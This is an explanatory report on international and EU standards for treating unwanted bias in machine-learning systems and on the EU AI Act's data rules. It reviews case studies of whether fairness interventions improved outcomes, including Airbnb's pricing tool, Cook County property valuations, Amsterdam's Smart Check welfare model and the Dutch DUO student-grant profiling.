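ISO/IEC TS 12791 extends standards work from measuring bias to treating it. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), covers a system from conception to disposal. Before building anything, the developer identifies the people affected, the sources of data and the criteria for accepting the finished system. Later stages cover labels, adjustments to the data, tests of the data and of the running system, and repeated checks as conditions change. The draft also has a clause on systems that several organisations develop together, the usual situation for a hospital or employer that buys a tool it cannot retrain.

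TS 12791 defines an at-risk group as a "subset of stakeholders that can be adversely affected by unwanted bias" and notes that such groups can emerge where other groups intersect. *Gender Shades* made the same point with its figures for darker-skinned women, but the note refers to TR 24027, not to any audit. The specification covers only systems that sort things into categories (classification) or predict a number (regression), so it applies to a hiring score but not to a story written by a chatbot.

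The engineers' association IEEE began work on its own standard in 2017, a year after the COMPAS audit, and completed it as IEEE 7003-2024. The timing suggests a link but does not establish one. The standard describes a process in which developers identify who could be affected, check whether the data represent those people, monitor the system for changes, and record all this in a "bias profile". The European draft uses the same term, though it is unclear whether the term came from the IEEE standard.

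The ISO/IEC 5259 series deals with data quality in general. It covers vocabulary and examples (Part 1), quality measures (Part 2), requirements for managing data quality (Part 3) and a process framework (Part 4). Part 4 matters for bias because some of its content counts as a requirement of TS 12791. The series treats unrepresentative data as one of many faults, alongside errors and missing records. There is no demonstrable link between the series and a bias audit. A European technical report, *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), adapts the Part 2 measures for European users.

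### What Article 10 of the AI Act requires

These documents are voluntary, but Article 10 of the AI Act will bind companies that provide high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit, education and welfare. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) sets out the article's text. Davenport chairs the working group that drafts the European standards on bias and datasets.

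Under Article 10, a provider must manage its training, validation and test data in a way that suits the system's purpose. Among other things, the provider must:

- account for its design choices and the origin of the data
- state its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure
- examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination
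- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases
- identify gaps in the data and ways to fill them.

The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. If a system involves no training, these requirements apply only to its test data.

The duty to state assumptions is the most relevant to the 2019 health care audit. A developer that used medical costs as a proxy for medical need would have to record that assumption. A reviewer could then question it, though recording a bad assumption does not correct it. Nothing in the text links the duty to that audit.

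Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not specify a fairness metric. Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a legal study, which finds that the Act mentions fairness in its introductory recitals but does not require it. The European Parliament had proposed a fairness principle, but the final text left it out. Davis and Schwemer expect that if fairness gains any practical meaning under the Act, it will come from harmonised standards or from related duties such as non-discrimination.

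### Sensitive data and the dates

A company that doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity cannot calculate an impact ratio by ethnicity. EU data protection law generally prohibits the processing of such "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation but not sex or age. Article 10(5) created an exception for finding and correcting bias. In its June 2025 form, before lawmakers revised the Act, the exception applied only where strictly necessary and on these conditions:

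- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and applies strong privacy protections, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- The provider records why it needed the data.

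Two of these conditions could hinder audits. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would prevent an independent auditor from examining the data the provider used. The duty to delete the data may leave a later auditor unable to repeat the test on the same people.

Davenport's group decided not to standardise Article 10(5), partly because it is a permission rather than a requirement. The group also lacked earlier work to build on and did not know how to turn phrases such as "strictly necessary" into a technical test. Companies must therefore judge for themselves whether they may collect the data that many of the fairness metrics require. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission beyond high-risk systems.

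That proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, which ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes as the first major revision of how the Act takes effect. The Omnibus also postponed the duties on high-risk systems, originally due to begin in August 2026. Article 10 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Some organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, starting on 2 December 2027, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026).

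### How the draft bias standard would work

The draft standard prEN 18283 would give companies a way to show that they comply with Article 10. Napolitano describes the steps for a provider:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. This lists grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, disability, age, religion and sexual orientation, and also less commonly tested ones such as language and property.
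2. Choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice. The draft acknowledges that no system can do best on every metric at once.
3. Fix the tolerances, meaning how much error is acceptable, before running any test.
4. Test the data and the system's output. Tests of real-world outcomes are only recommended.
5. Record all this in a bias profile, which becomes part of the technical documentation.

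Fixing the tolerance first stops a provider from seeing the result and then deciding it is good enough. The draft also requires the provider to show that the system is acceptable, rather than letting the provider presume so until a test proves otherwise. This requirement could make a large practical difference, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a provider of a hiring tool allows the miss rate for qualified women to exceed the rate for qualified men by up to 5 percentage points. It tests 100 qualified people of each sex, and the tool misses 22 women and 20 men. An ordinary significance test finds no reliable difference, so a provider that presumes its system fair would stop there. One common way to reverse the burden is to calculate the largest gap that the data make plausible:

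upper limit = (m₁ − m₂) + 1.645 × √[m₁(1 − m₁)/n₁ + m₂(1 − m₂)/n₂]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates for women and men, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers tested, and 1.645 sets the confidence level at 95%. The result is 2 + 1.645 × 5.8, or about 11.5 points. The tool fails because the true gap could be more than twice the tolerance. With the same miss rates, the provider would need to test about 1,000 people of each sex to pass.

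Under the reversed burden, a small sample makes it harder for the provider to pass, whereas in the National Physical Laboratory's tests of police software it made it easier for an algorithm to qualify as equitable. But the provider in the example could also have passed with its original 200 people by choosing a tolerance of 12 points. The protection therefore depends on the tolerance, which the draft lets the provider set. Similarly, BSI, the British standards body, summarises the related draft on risk management as requiring providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but not specifying acceptable levels itself.

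The draft's scope could create another loophole. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the German catalogue entry, states that the draft includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A company that defends skewed results the way Meta defended its job ads could try to write the skew into its specification. It would still have to satisfy the AI Act and discrimination law, but it could use the draft's wording to argue its case.

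### The companion draft on datasets

A second draft, CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18284 (*Quality and governance of datasets in AI*), covers training, validation and test data for any kind of AI. Its stated scope is the creation and management of datasets, with metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness.

In Davenport's June 2025 outline, the draft covered datasets from planning through collection, labelling and release to retirement. It treated bias in the raw data separately from bias in the labels people add, and referred to the bias standard for both. It also covered the independence of test data, since a model can do well on test examples that closely resemble its training examples and still fail on other data.

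The voluntary STANDING Together recommendations call for similar information about health datasets. The European draft would apply much more widely and could carry legal weight, but its metrics would still describe only the data, not the decisions that follow. A model trained on balanced data can still make unequal errors, as Linghu and colleagues found for face recognition, so the dataset draft should be paired with the bias draft's output tests.

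### How a draft becomes a harmonised standard

A draft has to pass through five stages:

1. The European Commission requests a standard. It did this for the AI Act in 2023 and amended the request in 2025.
2. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, called JTC 21, writes a draft. Commission officials attend its meetings and comment, but have no vote.
3. National standards bodies collect public comments and vote. This stage, the enquiry, lasts 12 weeks, according to Adam Leon Smith, in *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.
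4. The committee deals with the comments, and the national bodies normally hold a final vote.
5. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, which brings the presumption of conformity.

After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can still object. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

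The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft quality management standard, the first standard to be cited under the AI Act, failed its first enquiry vote. Too few countries voted in favour, they represented too small a share of the population, and the draft drew 1,288 comments. It still went from enquiry to citation in less than a year. If the bias standard moves at the same speed, the Commission will cite it in autumn 2027, only a couple of months before Article 10 begins to apply.

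In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft passes the enquiry, the national bodies may skip the final vote and leave all the comments for the next version. A draft that narrowly passes could therefore enter use with known faults, without the thorough revision it would have received had it narrowly failed. If the bias draft passes under these rules, critics who comment on it now may see no change until a second edition.

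The bias draft may also fail the European Commission's own check. In its February 2026 reply to an official inquiry, the Commission listed among its criteria that a standard should be clear enough to "leave no room for arbitrary choices". A standard that lets each provider choose both the metric and the tolerance may not meet that criterion, unless the Commission accepts that a written justification makes a choice non-arbitrary. If the Commission rejects the standard, it can write its own "common specifications", though in February it had no plans to.

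### Who writes the standards

Participants in JTC 21 come mainly through national standards bodies, and there is no public list of their employers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 participants, mostly from what they had written about themselves online:

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
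| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other or unclear | 29 | 20% |

The Commission instead cites a spring 2025 survey of the committee, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half. ETUC reports that 146 of 195 eligible people replied, but cautions that the respondents may not be representative. Corporate Europe Observatory's sample has its own bias, because consultants and company staff have more reason to advertise their committee work. Neither count shows who has the most influence.

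A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to share a line manager. Companies that already have internal bias policies can also offer them as a first draft, leaving later participants to argue for changes.

Civil society groups take part in the process. ETUC leads the committee's work on inclusiveness, and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, helps draft the standards. The EU also gives grants to consumer, environmental, trade union and small business organisations. The Commission argues that industry must play a central role because it has the technical expertise and will be the main user of the standards. This argument is reasonable for questions such as how to document a dataset, but much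 less so for how many more qualified women than men a tool may reject.

Anyone in a member country can comment during an enquiry, even without belonging to a standards body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains, but perhaps few people do. On the Lithuanian standards body's website, three drafts on data quality, including CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-1* (2025), closed with no recorded comments.

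Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about the secrecy of the process. In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

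### Whether companies should choose the metric

Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that lawmakers have handed hard questions of values to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. The committee can settle those questions itself, though it arguably lacks the legitimacy to do so, or look for a consensus that may not exist. The resulting standard may be too vague to guide anyone or too rigid to suit the variety of AI systems. The draft avoids rigidity by leaving the questions to providers, who have even less claim to decide them for the public.

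Other critics worry about enforcement. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company can "tick all the boxes" and still cause harm. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, acknowledged that a standard focused on process makes it harder to enforce an outcome. Napolitano points out that most providers in areas such as hiring and credit will assess their own systems. No outside auditor will have to check their metric, tolerance or test.

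Even so, there is a good case for choosing the metric to fit the context. The main metrics conflict when base rates differ between groups, so a single compulsory metric would be wrong for some uses. For example, the metric that suits allocating scarce nurses does not suit emergency triage. The biometric standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 also leaves the choice open.

This argument supports flexibility about the metric, but it doesn't justify keeping the choice secret. The bias profile goes to the provider's files and the authorities, so a rejected applicant will not learn which metric the provider used or how large a gap it accepted. If providers published the profile, they could still choose a suitable metric, and outsiders could compare the tolerances of competing products. The argument is also compatible with upper limits on the tolerance for particular uses, such as hiring. Equinet's *How to use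 the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025) lists ambiguous thresholds among the open problems for the equality bodies that will have to investigate complaints.

### The US turn against disparate impact

The United States has moved in the opposite direction. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a policy that looks neutral can be illegal if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, regardless of intent. The four-fifths guideline is a way to screen for such cases. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority.

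The order mainly argues that the doctrine all but presumes discrimination wherever outcomes differ, and so pushes employers to balance their workforce by race to avoid lawsuits. It says this is contrary to the Constitution's promise of equal treatment. The concern has some technical basis, since some methods of correcting unequal error rates, including the one Hardt and colleagues proposed, can set a different threshold for each group.

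Others object that software has no intentions. The health care algorithm of 2019 did not use race as an input, and no evidence emerged that anyone intended it to disadvantage Black patients. A law covering only deliberate discrimination would hardly have applied to it.

Agencies have acted on the order. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds. But Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Job applicants can still sue, and state and city laws such as New York's remain in force.

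Bias audits have mostly affected NIST's general guidance. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, lists fairness among the characteristics of trustworthy AI and uses the three kinds of bias from SP 1270. In March 2025, Wired reported that a new agreement for NIST's outside research partners dropped AI fairness from their tasks and prioritized reducing "ideological bias". That phrase refers to a model's political slant, which requires different tests from those for unequal error rates. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

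NIST's measurement work has proved more durable, and the agency was still publishing face recognition error rates by region of birth, age and sex in 2026. American influence on the international documents does not depend entirely on the federal government, because the American National Standards Institute, a private body, runs the secretariat of the ISO/IEC committee that wrote TR 24027 and TS 12791.

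## Studies of whether better fairness scores bring better outcomes, 2021 to 2026

Most of the standards and settlements described so far call for better fairness scores, on the assumption that people will then be treated better. Few studies have tested this assumption. The most careful one covers property tax in and around Chicago, where a new valuation model halved an unfair gap in the city but made no detectable difference in the suburbs. In the Netherlands, Amsterdam corrected a biased welfare model, but bias returned in a live trial. The Dutch national student grant agency repaid thousands of people without building a better model.

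### What would count as evidence

A convincing study of whether an audit improved outcomes needs three things:

- a comparison group of similar people or organisations that the audit did not affect
- a measure other than the audited one, preferably something people care about for its own sake, such as interviews, tax bills or benefits paid
- follow-up in use, with figures from real decisions made after the change

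The *Gender Shades* re-audit had something close to a comparison group but measured only error rates. The Meta settlement produced figures from live ads but did not count the homes or jobs people obtained. The kidney policy meets all three conditions, but it corrected a fixed formula that doctors had used for years.

### What a survey of audits found

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest review of what audits achieve. It covers 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 and selected audits by journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies, companies and regulators. For each kind of auditor, the researchers looked for documented consequences, such as a fine, a new policy or a change to the algorithm. They found that only some audits had the effects the auditors wanted, and that the impact of academic audits was often unclear. Among papers that audited a product,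 model or algorithm, about a third of abstracts mentioned bias but only 14% mentioned accountability.

Journalists had the most impact. Their investigations helped to end the use of a liver transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Lawyers and campaigners in Britain helped to overturn an algorithm that graded school exams and to halt another that sorted visa applications. In Idaho they won an injunction against algorithmic welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities. In all four cases the authorities stopped using an algorithm or its results rather than making it fairer.

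Birhane and colleagues conclude that audits work better when auditors name a specific target and make specific demands. The researchers think this matters more than whether the auditor is an insider or an outsider. Companies may find it easy to limit audits they commission themselves. The hiring software firm HireVue set the scope of its own audit, and announced changes only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

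The comparison favors journalists because the survey compares two of the most prominent newsrooms with hundreds of ordinary conference papers. The survey also counts media coverage as an impact and does not estimate how many people were better off. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) concludes from the survey that auditors should say why they are assessing a system and what they hope to achieve, as well as how they will measure it.

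### Airbnb's pricing tool and uneven adoption

In November 2015 Airbnb offered its hosts a free tool that automatically sets a property's nightly price. *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* (2021), by Shunyuan Zhang, Nitin Mehta and two colleagues, is an unusually direct study of the tool's outcomes, although the tool was not designed as a fairness measure. The researchers followed 9,396 randomly selected properties, mostly in seven large US cities, from July 2015 to August 2017, and judged hosts' race from profile photographs, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Can an AI Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* (2021). During that time 2,118 hosts adopted the tool.

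Before the tool became available, white hosts earned $12.16 more a day than Black hosts with similar properties in similar places. Both groups charged about the same, but demand for Black hosts' properties was 20% lower, which the researchers attribute to racial bias among guests.

Hosts who adopted the tool charged 5.7% less on average and earned 8.6% more. The price cut was similar for Black and white hosts, but it increased bookings more for Black hosts. Rotman Insights Hub puts the gain at $13.92 a night for Black hosts and $5.22 for white hosts. The revenue gap fell by 71.3% among adopters but grew among all hosts. The researchers attribute this growth to Black hosts being 41% less likely to adopt the tool.

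An example with these gains and invented adoption rates shows how this can happen:

| | White hosts | Black hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Share who adopt the tool | 40% | 10% |
| Gain for each adopter | $5.22 | $13.92 |
| Average gain across all hosts | $2.09 | $1.39 |

The overall gap grows by 70 cents, to $12.86, although the tool helps each Black adopter far more than each white one.

However, the published averages do not quite fit this explanation. If hosts who don't adopt earn the same as before, the overall gap widens only when the Black adoption rate is less than 37.5% of the white rate (5.22 ÷ 13.92). The Black rate was 41% lower, or 59% of the white rate. If 40% of white hosts and 23.6% of Black hosts adopted, the gap would narrow to about $10.96. Uneven adoption clearly wasted much of the tool's benefit, but something else probably contributed to the wider gap. Perhaps adopters' lower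 prices drew guests away from hosts who didn't adopt, who made up a larger share of Black hosts than of white hosts.

An audit of the tool's output would have missed all of this, because the tool recommended similar prices for similar properties whatever the host's race. Mehta argues in *Can AI address racial disparity in pricing?* that these similar prices were themselves a problem. The tool learned mostly from white hosts' bookings, so its prices suited white hosts better. Mehta would let designers use race, or characteristics linked to it, if they can show that this reduces the disparity.

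The comparison of adopters with other hosts also has a weakness, because hosts chose whether to adopt and those who did may have differed in ways the researchers could not observe.

### Property valuations in a moving market

Liu's study of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, comes closest to meeting the three conditions. It examines what happened when the county replaced the algorithm that values homes for property tax. Homeowners there cannot opt out of having their homes valued this way.

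The tax is fair if every home is assessed at the same share of its market price. For years the county had assessed cheaper homes at a higher share, so their owners paid a higher effective tax rate. The *Chicago Tribune* documented this in 2017. A new assessor took office the following year and introduced a machine learning model with much finer location data. The timing suggests that the investigation contributed to the reform, but Liu tested only the reform's effect.

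Liu measured the unfairness as a slope:

ln(assessed value ÷ sale price) = constant + slope × ln(sale price)

A slope of zero is fair, and a negative slope means cheaper homes are over-assessed. In 2020 Chicago's slope was about −0.43, after allowing for the racial make-up of neighbourhoods. At that slope, a home that costs twice as much as another is assessed at a 26% smaller share of its price.

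The county revalues a third of its territory each year, so the new model reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. Areas that did not yet have the model could serve as a comparison group. Liu used 176,567 sales from 2018 to 2022 and subtracted the change in the slope elsewhere from the change in Chicago. The reform raised Chicago's slope by 0.216, which removed about half of the unfairness, and the improvement lasted for the two years Liu followed.

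The assessment of a $200,000 home fell by 19.4% relative to that of a $543,000 home. If all of this change came from a lower assessment for the cheaper home, its owner would save about $660 a year. The effect was the same size in the final values after appeals, which determine tax bills, even though owners of expensive homes appeal more often and more successfully.

The suburbs had different results:

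| Area and year of reform | Average error before | Average error after | Effect on the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2021 | 40.0% | 28.0% | about half the unfairness removed |
| Northern suburbs, 2022 | 17.1% | 15.9% | no meaningful change |
| Southern suburbs, 2023 | 26.7% | about the same | no detectable change |

In the north, the old values were fairly accurate, so there was little to correct. The southern suburbs are harder to explain, because their slope in 2017 was −0.46, as bad as Chicago's. Liu's explanation is that changes in house prices had already corrected part of the error. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods and rose by only about a quarter in the most expensive fifth.

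Assessed values stay fixed between revaluations, so uneven price growth changes their fairness. Suppose the county values a $100,000 home at $130,000 and a $400,000 home at $360,000, or 130% and 90% of their prices. If the cheaper home's price then rises by 40% and the more expensive one's by 10%, the same assessments are 93% and 82% of the new prices. Most of the unfairness disappears without any change to the algorithm or the assessed values. In the southern suburbs, uneven price growth moved the slope from −0.46 to −0.38 before any revaluation.

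Price growth in the cheapest neighbourhoods then stalled in 2023, just as the new model set values at the level projected from earlier growth. Those values were therefore too high in the places where prices had been rising fastest.

Liu calls this "fairness drift" and argues that auditors should test a valuation system when prices in different parts of the market start to diverge, instead of once a year. An audit of a valuation system can go out of date even if the system doesn't change, whereas audits of language models go out of date because providers change the models. An audit of Chicago alone would have rated the algorithm highly, even though it appeared useless in the southern suburbs.

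The study covers only three areas, so chance is hard to rule out, and the strictest test Liu ran could not have given a p-value below 0.33 whatever the data. The reform also changed several things at once, including a step in 2021 that directly adjusted values to reduce the unfairness. When Chicago's 2024 revaluation omitted that step, about 70% of the improvement remained. The slope is also much the same kind of measure that earlier critics of the county had used, so the second condition is only partly met. This matters less here than it would elsewhere, because buyers and sellers set the sale prices, and assessed values directly affect what people pay in property tax.

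### Amsterdam's attempt to correct a welfare model

Amsterdam also wanted to replace a flawed human process with a fairer model. Its caseworkers decide which welfare applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit applicants at home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to flag fewer people and flag them more accurately.

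Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations and gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits. It did not use sex, nationality or age. Amsterdam consulted outside experts and tested for bias, and all the official bodies it asked approved the experiment. But a council of welfare recipients and advocates objected in March 2022 that the experiment was out of proportion when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

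The city gave journalists the model's code and ran tests for them on its confidential data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
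| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last row shows that a flag was less reliable for Dutch applicants. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed over the same conflict between measures. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

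To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among cases that had not deserved investigation, it did the reverse. On the test data, the gap in wrongful flags by nationality almost disappeared. But the gap in the reliability of flags grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not checked.

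The city then used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications from June to August 2023, and the bias came back in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at choosing whom to investigate.

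Nobody has fully explained the reversal. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports thinks this mismatch led the city to set the threshold too low. That would explain the extra flags but not why the bias changed direction.

Chance may have played a part. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of applicants, and half of the 1,600 were women, a gap of 22% or more between the sexes would arise by chance almost one time in ten. Even so, the city could no longer say that its model was fair, which had been the main argument for using it.

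Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped Smart Check in November 2023, although some of the team wanted another year to improve it. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to its own analysis. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but still includes the city's statement from before the trial that the model treats groups more equally than existing practice.

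The journalists had to trust the city's totals, and the city could not fully reproduce its own results when it repeated parts of its analysis. Any auditor who depends on the audited organisation for data may receive data that do not represent how the system works.

### Repayment to Dutch students

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, did far more harm with a much simpler algorithm. Students who live away from their parents get about €200 a month more in grants. From 2012 to 2023, DUO decided whose address to check by scoring students on their type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. It gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents. DUO scored more than 350,000 people, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026).

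None of the three characteristics is ethnicity, but together they partly reveal it. In 2023 journalists found that 97% of the 376 students whom lawyers had represented against accusations of cheating were from ethnic minorities. This was a strong warning, but it didn't measure the algorithm's bias because lawyers' clients are not a random sample.

The education minister stopped DUO from using the algorithm and ordered an investigation. The consultancy PwC concluded that the system had indirectly discriminated against students from ethnic minorities (DutchNews.nl, 2024). The nonprofit Algorithm Audit then analysed DUO's scores using national statistics on students' origins.

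Holstege and colleagues later tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without data on ethnicity. Their software searched the 2014 records of 214,599 students for clusters with unusual rates of high-risk ratings. In one cluster, DUO had rated 50% of students as high risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two. They estimate that 41% of the students in that cluster had a non-European migration background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others. They compared ratings instead of errors because DUO had checked the living arrangements of only 3,179 students.

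In 2024 the government apologised and set aside €61 million to refund all of the roughly 10,000 people whom DUO had fined or ordered to repay a grant since 2012. The minister did not want students to have to fight their cases one by one, and cited an earlier scandal in which parents wrongly accused of child benefit fraud had waited years for repayment (DutchNews.nl, *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded*, 2024).

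Repayment has been slow. Delta's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* reports an initial payment of €200,000 to several dozen students, and Erasmus Magazine's *Repayment of unjust DUO fines could take years* warned of a long wait for the rest. The government has since added compensation for the discrimination itself. According to DutchNews.nl's *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation*, about 12,000 students whom inspectors visited at home are to get €500 each, and 10,000 who lost grants or faced other penalties are to get €2,000 each. Students can claim more if they have evidence of greater losses. The scheme is expected to cost €80 million.

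The two Dutch cases ended differently largely because their remedies had different requirements. Amsterdam's correction was based on past cases but had to work for future applicants, and it had to satisfy one definition of fairness without harming groups the city had not checked. DUO needed only a list of the people it had penalised and a government willing to pay them. It did not have to work out who had really been living at home, so some of the refunds probably go to students who broke the rules.

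Refunds for past decisions do not make future checks fair. Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism recommended that public bodies stop using data to profile people when delivering services, and cited DUO as an example. The commission objected that filtering people by postcode, education or income can easily lead to illegal discrimination, even if nobody intends it.
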